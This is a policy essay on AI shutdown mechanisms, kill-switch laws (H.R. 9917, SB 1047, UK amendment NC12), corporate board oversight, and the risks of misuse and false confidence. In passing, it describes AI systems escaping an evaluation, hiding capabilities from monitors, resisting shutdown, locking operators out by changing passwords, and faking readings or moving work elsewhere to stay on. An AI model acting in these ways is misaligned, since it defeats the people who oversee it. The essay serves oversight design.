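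A board would also struggle to make urgent decisions. Under OpenAI's rule, staff must decide within 30 minutes of an alert, which is barely enough time to get a majority of directors on a call. The board's judgement is more useful for less urgent questions, such as whether to resume after an incident, whether a safety document is good enough, or whether to start the largest run of the year.

A board can get facts independently of managers without doing the technical work itself, as financial auditing shows. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the audit committee of a company listed in the United States has had to appoint and oversee the outside auditor. It can hire its own advisers at the company's expense and must have a channel for employees' anonymous complaints about the accounts. These rules apply to Anthropic's accounts once its shares are listed, but the act requires nothing similar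 for the company's models. In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023), Jonas Schuett proposed a partial equivalent, a team inside the company that is independent of senior management and reports to the board.

A team like that could have helped OpenAI's directors in 2022. An internal auditor who routinely compared launches with safety approvals would probably have noticed the test in India, and might have asked about ChatGPT. The team could be small, since it would check others' work rather than repeat every evaluation. It would cost far less than the monitoring itself, which OpenAI says uses roughly 20% as much computing power as what it monitors.

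Internal auditors may not be loyal to the board, because they know their next job in the company may depend on a manager they have criticised. A board can reduce this problem if it alone can set their pay and dismiss them. It can also bring in outside evaluators. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to accept evaluators who work inside the company, and they could brief the directors and trustees as well as the managers. But a board that hears two technical accounts of the same incident still needs someone loyal to it who can judge which is better.

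A direct reporting line would help most when a halt goes wrong. If the Control Room log sent the committee an automatic notice whenever a job kept running after a stop order, directors would have learned of a failure like the one on 20 September within minutes. They could then ask the chief executive why the run was still going, without touching any controls themselves, and the chief executive would have a strong incentive to have an answer. The committee would need to keep such notices secure and rare, since its members would learn to ignore frequent routine alerts.

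Rehearsals could find such faults before an emergency. If an automatic shutdown fails one time in five, a single test has a 20% chance of exposing the fault, and ten independent tests have an 89% chance. A test that idles 100,000 chips for half an hour would cost $100,000 if each chip rents for, say, $2 an hour. That is far less than the cost of a leading training run, though a poorly planned test could also lose work that staff had not saved. Directors would learn more from an unannounced test ordered by the committee than from one scheduled by the team that built the system.

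One compromise would let the committee's chair order a named officer to pause a research job for 48 hours, until the full committee could vote. A mistaken pause would delay the research by two days, and the short limit would make the power hard to abuse. The same power over a public service would be much riskier, because a mistake could cut off hospitals and businesses. The officer would need protection from dismissal for obeying the chair, or the chief executive could block the pause by threatening to fire the officer.

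Staff also have to accept the decision. In 2023, OpenAI's directors gave employees a one-line reason, and almost all of them sided against the board. If a company had published the conditions for a pause and practised it with the people who would carry it out, the board's order would be more familiar and fewer people would treat it as a coup. That might be enough for a pause of a few days. If the board wanted to stop the main product for months, employees would worry about the value of their shares, and those who disagreed could still leave for a rival that wanted to keep going.

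## Laws that require developers to build the means of shutdown

Directors who order a halt need a shutdown mechanism already in place, as well as willing staff. A company may see little reason to pay for a mechanism it hopes never to use, but laws in several other industries have forced companies to build one, with mixed results.

### Wiretaps

American police have long been able to get a court order to listen to a suspect's phone calls. On the old copper network, a technician could do this by attaching a wire to the right line. Digital exchanges and mobile phones made it harder, so in 1994 Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA). It requires phone companies to be able to:

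- isolate one customer's calls and let the police intercept them as they happen;
- isolate the data on whom the customer calls and who calls them;
- deliver both to the police at another location;
- do all this unobtrusively and without exposing other customers' calls.

Under CALEA, the police can't dictate how a company designs its network, and an employee of the company has to activate each tap in its exchanges. The law therefore lets the police compel a company to carry out a tap rather than carry it out themselves. Congress authorised $500 million to help companies change older equipment, and a court can fine a company up to $10,000 a day for failing to comply.

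Phone companies originally had until October 1998 to comply with CALEA, but the telecoms regulator moved the deadline to June 2000, almost six years after the law passed. CALEA has worked fairly well for ordinary phone calls, but it doesn't cover most messaging apps, and a phone company doesn't have to decrypt messages if it lacks the key. In 2005, the regulator extended the law to broadband providers and to internet phone services that connect to the ordinary phone network, but by then people had many other ways to communicate.

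In October 2014, the FBI's director, James Comey, complained in a speech at the Brookings Institution that the bureau had legal authority to intercept communications under a court order, but "we often lack the technical ability to do so". The courts' wiretap report for 2014 makes the problem look smaller. It lists 3,554 authorised wiretaps. Police encountered encryption in 25 of them and could not break it in four. But police may not bother to request a wiretap they expect to fail, and Comey was also worried about locked phones, which the report doesn't cover.

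### Runaway trades

Some American stockbrokers used to let clients send orders straight to an exchange without any checks. The Securities and Exchange Commission banned this in November 2010, six months after a "flash crash" in which share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Its market access rule requires brokers to run automatic checks that stop an order from reaching the exchange if it exceeds preset financial limits or if its price or size suggests a mistake. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

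About a year after the rule took effect, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. According to the SEC's order of October 2013, a technician had installed new software on only seven of the eight servers that sent out Knight's orders. The eighth still had old code, which a new type of order accidentally triggered. That code turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. During the crisis, engineers removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made those servers malfunction too.

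Knight had set financial limits but hadn't connected them to the software that sent the orders. The rule failed to prevent the accident mainly because the firm hadn't properly built what the rule required. The SEC fined Knight $12 million, a small fraction of its trading loss.

European law goes further and explicitly requires a kill switch. Since 2018, firms that trade by algorithm have needed "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel all their outstanding orders. Britain kept similar rules after leaving the EU. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London who wanted to sell $58 million of shares accidentally created an order for $444 billion. The bank's automatic controls blocked $255 billion of it, and the bank sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest. British regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million because better controls would have rejected the whole order.

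### Driverless cars in California

Companies need a permit from California's Department of Motor Vehicles to run driverless cars in the state, so the department can stop a fleet by suspending its permit. In August 2023, after a series of incidents, the department asked Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, to halve its fleet in San Francisco. On 2 October, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which ran her over, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

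The department could easily stop Cruise's cars, but it had trouble finding out what they had done. It suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October with immediate effect. It said that Cruise had not initially shown it footage of the dragging, which it had learned about from another government agency. Cruise said it had played the full video. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that staff had tried to play it but a bad internet connection had interfered, and that they had not pointed out the dragging.

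In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around police cars holding back traffic, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept driving on city streets. The order could be applied precisely because the cars' software already distinguishes freeways from other roads. The US order against Fable 5 could not be applied as precisely, because Anthropic didn't know its users' nationalities.

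Recalls also work well, because the company controls every car and can update the software remotely. Cruise recalled 950 cars this way in November 2023. However, an update may not fix the problem. In late 2025, a school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo's cars were still illegally passing stopped school buses after a software update. The district could check because its buses have cameras. Some problems also take time to fix, and Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports that one of two recalls in November 2026 had no remedy yet.

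Since July 2026, California has also required companies to respond to emergency geofencing messages. When emergency officials mark an area as off limits, the company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it. The rule is too new for much evidence on how well it works, but it is unusually clear about who can give the order, what the company must do and how quickly.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

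Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9917, according to the official record of the US House of Representatives. Like CALEA, it would leave the controls with the company. The text before the US House of Representatives requires covered companies to be able to:

- stop a model's inference;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use;
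- shut the system down.

CISA, the Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency, would write the detailed rules within 90 days. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a "graduated response framework" that runs from slowing a system down to shutting it down fully. The bill's text is weaker, requiring the agency only to consider mandating graduated measures, such as limiting the system's speed, disabling one capability or moving users to a backup or an earlier version. The agency must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

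The department could give an emergency order once it determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. These incidents include:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut down;
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
- a system hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

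After an order, the procedure would be as follows.

1. The company takes the measures ordered. As soon as practicable, it must also preserve the model's weights and operating data, notify users and confirm to the department that it has obeyed.
2. The department verifies this through an audit, operating data, a site inspection or another forensic review.
3. The company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile.
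4. The department has five days to answer. If it doesn't, the company has lost.
5. The company can also take the order to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

Preserving the weights keeps evidence and makes it possible to restart the system if the order was a mistake. The mandatory check is better than the sworn statements that the FTC accepted when it ordered companies to delete algorithms. But CISA would need staff who could do the checking, and the bill doesn't fund them.

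A company that ignored an emergency order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. That is about 15 times the daily revenue of the smallest company covered, which has $500 million in annual revenue. But a company with more than $7.3 billion in annual revenue from the model would lose more by switching it off than by paying the penalty. The attorney general could also ask a court to intervene, and defying a court is much riskier for executives than paying a penalty.

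Other breaches, such as failing to maintain the required controls, could cost a company up to $2 million a day, but a technical defect doesn't count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This encourages companies to test and repair their controls, but a company whose shutdown mechanism failed during a real emergency could also escape a penalty by fixing it four weeks later. The bill doesn't require drills that might reveal the defect earlier.

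### Four hard cases

The bill covers a company that operates a large AI system, makes "such technology" available to others through an interface, a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. It is unclear whether "such technology" means one particular system or all of the company's large systems, and much of the bill's coverage depends on the answer.

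| Case | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| A model that the company uses only internally | Not covered, because no outsider has access | Covered if the company sells other large models and earns enough from them |
| A new model with no revenue in the previous year | Not covered until the following year at the earliest | Covered if the company's older models earned enough |
| A developer that only publishes weights | Not covered, because a download is not a hosted service | Possibly covered if it also operates the model and earns enough from it, but it still couldn't stop other people's copies |
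| An incident that begins in structured testing | No emergency order, because the bill excludes tests | An order is possible once the model leaves the test environment |

The broad reading seems better for the first two cases. Leading developers replace their models every few months, so under the narrow reading most models would be obsolete before the law applied to them. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and had moved on to Fable 5.2 by November. A court would probably hesitate to adopt a reading that made the law nearly useless. But even under the broad reading, the law wouldn't cover a laboratory that sells nothing while it develops its first powerful model. If that laboratory launched the model in January 2027 and earned $600 million from it that year, the law wouldn't cover the laboratory until January 2028.

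The revenue threshold also excludes the firm in Colgan and colleagues' scenario, unless the firm is much bigger than "mid-sized" suggests. The law would cover the developer that licensed the model to the firm, but that developer has no control over the hacking agent. For open-weight models, the law might work better when applied to the companies that host them. It would arguably cover a cloud company that earned $500 million from running someone else's model, and that company could stop the copies it runs.

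CISA could close some of these gaps, because the bill requires it to update the definitions every year and to consider how developers make weights available. But it couldn't give developers the ability to stop a copy of a model on someone else's computer. Requiring that ability would in effect ban them from publishing large models.

The testing exclusion is the strangest gap, since it might exempt the Hugging Face break-in, which Lieu's office says the bill addresses. The bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the break-in "occurred during an internal evaluation". The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the test ended when the models got out. OpenAI could reply that the evaluation was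 still "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. Limiting the exclusion to conduct that stays inside the test environment would settle whether it covers such escapes.

Lieu's office also says the bill addresses the problems with Fable 5. But a way around the model's safeguards prompted that order, and the bill does not treat such a workaround as a covered incident in itself. The government might argue that a model is out of control if a user can make it do something its developer has forbidden. Without that argument, the government would have had to wait for serious damage or use export law again.

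The size threshold can also change, because a system counts as large if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at the "prevailing market price" of cloud computing. At an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours, enough for about 7 × 10²⁵ operations if each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. If the price halves, the threshold doubles to about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations. A model between the two figures could then no longer be covered by the law, despite being just as dangerous, unless the law uses the price at the time the model was developed.

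### California's vetoed bill

California came close to requiring a shutdown capability in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Before they started training such a model, developers would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown". They would also have had to write down the conditions for using it. Operators of large computing clusters would have needed a similar ability to stop the resources a customer was using to train or run models.

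SB 1047 would have handled two of the four hard cases better than H.R. 9917. Its full shutdown requirement included training, and it had no revenue test, so it would have covered both internal models and brand-new ones. For open weights, Wiener narrowed an early draft after developers objected that they couldn't shut down copies on other people's computers. The final version covered only copies that the developer controlled, so developers could have complied, but published copies outside their control could have kept running.

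SB 1047 would not have given any official emergency power to order a shutdown, though the attorney general could have sued and asked a court for an injunction. The bill would therefore have created the technical ability to shut models down while adding less new legal authority to use it, which is the reverse of the usual problem.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by their cost and size, although smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. A year later, he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents but doesn't require a means of shutdown.

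### The proposals in Congress

Three broader federal proposals were pending in early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Main difference | Ability it would mostly improve |
|---|---|---|
| Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act | Sets no binding federal safety standards | Judging the system |
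| Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act | Requires approval before an advanced model's release | Acting before copies spread |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Places government evaluators inside AI companies and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow | Seeing and judging the system |

These proposals complement H.R. 9917, which would make companies build the means of carrying out an order but would do little to help the government decide whether to give one. Evaluators already working inside a company could tell the government about an incident within hours, while H.R. 9917 would give the company 15 days to report it. They might also notice if the shutdown mechanism didn't work.

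Approval before release would be especially useful for open-weight models, but it wouldn't stop a model from escaping during a test. The proposed SAFE AI Act's limits on growing capabilities might prevent an escape if the regulator could apply them during training. However, most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start, which is a long time when developers release new models every few months.

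Neither these proposals nor H.R. 9917 had become law by 4 December. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

### The British amendment

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed emergency powers in an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says that the campaign group worked with Sobel on the amendment and that more than ten MPs from several parties supported it. Under UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), regulations could let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre or of AI systems it makes available. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that AI had contributed to a security breach or failure that posed a catastrophic risk.

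The amendment is more practical than H.R. 9917 about preparation. If ministers created the power, the regulations would have to cover:

- the equipment a data centre needs in order to comply;
- secure channels through which the minister can send an order;
- regular emergency exercises to check that the operator can receive the order and carry it out safely;
- an investigation and fixes before the data centre resumes work.

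Failing to meet these requirements would be a crime. If the minister reasonably believed that an operator was committing this crime or was about to, officials could close the premises or turn off the systems themselves. To use this authority, the government would still need staff who could find the right machines and switch off any backup power.

NC12's shutdown power also doesn't cover models being tested before release. It applies only to AI available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to providers of essential services. A British data centre could therefore be subject to rules about equipment and drills while training a model, but the minister couldn't order that model shut down if it escaped before anyone outside had access. A power to shut down the whole data centre wouldn't help, because the definition of an emergency has the same limit.

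Members of the House of Lords later took up the idea. The Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones called such powers a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. In early September 2026, ministers were also exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threatened national security, according to Howse (2026) in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*. A week later, the Cabinet Office opposed a kill switch and said the UK "cannot simply turn AI off", according to Lloyd (2026) in *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*.

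The government's main reason was that a British block has no effect abroad. According to Slashdot, Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, agreed that cutting off access would do little to protect Britain from superintelligent systems built in the United States. This is a good argument against relying on a national block. If criminals abroad use an American model to attack a British hospital, cutting off British users' access to that model does not protect the hospital.

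The objection that a developer may be based abroad is weaker against NC12, which would also let ministers shut down machines in Britain. If the attacking agent runs in a London data centre, stopping it there helps wherever the developer is based. The UK may not host many of the most dangerous systems, so ministers might rarely need the power. But the equipment and drills could be useful even if ministers used the power only once.

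In October, the government tabled a different amendment to the same bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that it would help officials understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Smith (2026) was more critical, writing in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that ministers would get broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and penalise those that refused. Smith also cited research finding that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and worried that more regulation would slow access further.

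The government had rejected a power to stop AI and asked for powers to examine it. That order is reasonable, since ministers need to understand an incident before they can choose a response. On 30 November, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to unite behind the principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). International agreement would answer the objection about models abroad, but the government would still need a way to stop a dangerous system at home.

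### Whether attackers could use the mechanism

A mechanism that gives a government access to a private system can also give intruders access. In October 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese hackers known as Salt Typhoon had broken into American phone companies and may have reached the systems that handle court-ordered wiretaps. The FBI and CISA confirmed in November that the hackers had copied some information covered by such orders. In Greece in 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders used the wiretapping functions in Vodafone's network to listen to about 100 phones, including the prime minister's.

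These cases are strong evidence that intruders will target mechanisms built for the authorities. They are weaker evidence about AI shutdowns, because a spy may use a wiretap secretly for months, whereas everyone notices when a popular AI service goes down. A brief outage could still help an attacker, for instance if hospitals' defences depended on the service. In Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), one British MP raised this danger in imported technology, warning that hundreds of Chinese-made buses in Norway and Denmark contained kill switches that could have disabled whole public transport networks.

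The security risk of a government shutdown channel depends on what the channel can do. If it carries commands that the machines obey automatically, anyone who takes it over can stop them. If it only carries messages to the company's staff, an impostor also has to fool the staff, but the staff may be slow to act on a real order or may refuse it. NC12's secure channels could work this way, and H.R. 9917 doesn't require any technical link to the government.

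In the Washington Examiner article *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen describe a different threat, a rogue AI that changes the passwords on its own servers and locks out the people trying to stop it. They dismiss such scenarios as science fiction that makes for bad policy. However likely the scenario is, it is useful for designing a kill switch. A switch that relies on the same passwords as the AI system would fail when the company needed it, so it needs separate credentials and preferably separate machines.

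### Mistakes

Accidental shutdown is another risk, and it grows with the number of switches. Suppose that 20 companies each have a switch controlled by one person, who has a 1% chance of using it by mistake in a given year. The chance of at least one mistaken shutdown is about 18%. If each switch requires two people to agree, and they make mistakes independently, the chance falls to 0.2%.

But requiring two people makes a real shutdown harder. If each is available 90% of the time, both are available only 81% of the time. A better arrangement is to have three people and require any two to agree:

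| Who must agree | Chance that enough people are available in an emergency | Chance of a mistaken shutdown at any of 20 companies in a year |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 90% | 18% |
| Two people out of two | 81% | 0.2% |
| Two people out of three | 97% | 0.6% |

The third arrangement does better than a single person on both measures. The figures are invented and assume that the three people make errors independently, so they would be worse if one convincing fake message could fool all three.

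Even a correct decision to stop an AI system can have bad effects if the system has no safe way of stopping. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars blocked the streets when they stopped at dark traffic lights to wait for confirmation from remote staff. An AI agent that stopped instantly while moving a hospital's records could leave them in disorder. H.R. 9917's option of moving users to a backup or an earlier version would help only if the company had prepared one.

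### Political misuse

A government might also use a shutdown power to punish a company or silence its users, and H.R. 9917 does little to prevent this. Its definition of a loss-of-control scenario doesn't require any harm, so an AI agent that ignored an instruction in a "high-stakes context" might qualify. An order could also require the company to suspend particular accounts, including ones the department considered likely to break the law or the company's terms of service. No judge would have to approve the order in advance. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains dangerously unclear who would trigger a shutdown switch, what it would turn off and when that would be justified.

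Supporters can reply that the government already has cruder powers. Lieu's office complains that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Fable 5. Under H.R. 9917, the government would at least have to act in proportion to the incident, report to Congress and consider an appeal. That would be an improvement if the new power replaced the old one, but the government would still have export law and could use it to avoid those safeguards.

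NC12 has better protection in some respects. The minister would have to explain a shutdown to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate. If officials closed a site or turned off its systems because the operator was breaking the rules, the High Court could cancel their action and order compensation. H.R. 9917 could also provide for compensation, and could make an order expire after, say, 72 hours unless a judge extended it. That would leave time to deal with an emergency, but a government with a weak case would soon have to defend it before a judge.

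### False confidence

In his veto message, Newsom warned that SB 1047 could give the public "a false sense of security". A law that requires a kill switch may persuade people that someone can stop any dangerous AI, even though the law covers only some companies and the switch can't shut down copies that others run from published weights.

Companies could also become overconfident. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, supports H.R. 9917 partly because "brakes are the reason cars go fast". He expects developers with good controls to release products faster and enter higher-stakes markets. That is attractive if the controls work as well as the developers think.

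Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company without a kill switch runs 10 risky projects a year, each with a 1% chance of a disaster, for an expected 0.1 disasters a year. It then installs a switch that it believes would prevent 90% of disasters, and feels safe enough to run 50 projects a year. If the switch is that good, the expected number falls to 0.05. If the switch prevents only half of disasters, the expected number rises to 0.25, and installing it has made the company more dangerous. The switch would have to prevent 80% of disasters to keep the expected number at 0.1.

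The risk that a kill switch will fail is a reason to test it rather than do without it. Knight Capital's chief executive could have certified its controls in good faith and still been wrong, because nobody had checked whether the limits were connected to the trading software. Of SB 1047, H.R. 9917 and NC12, only NC12 would require regular shutdown exercises. These exercises would be more informative if a team played an AI trying to stay on, for example by sending false readings or moving work to another site.
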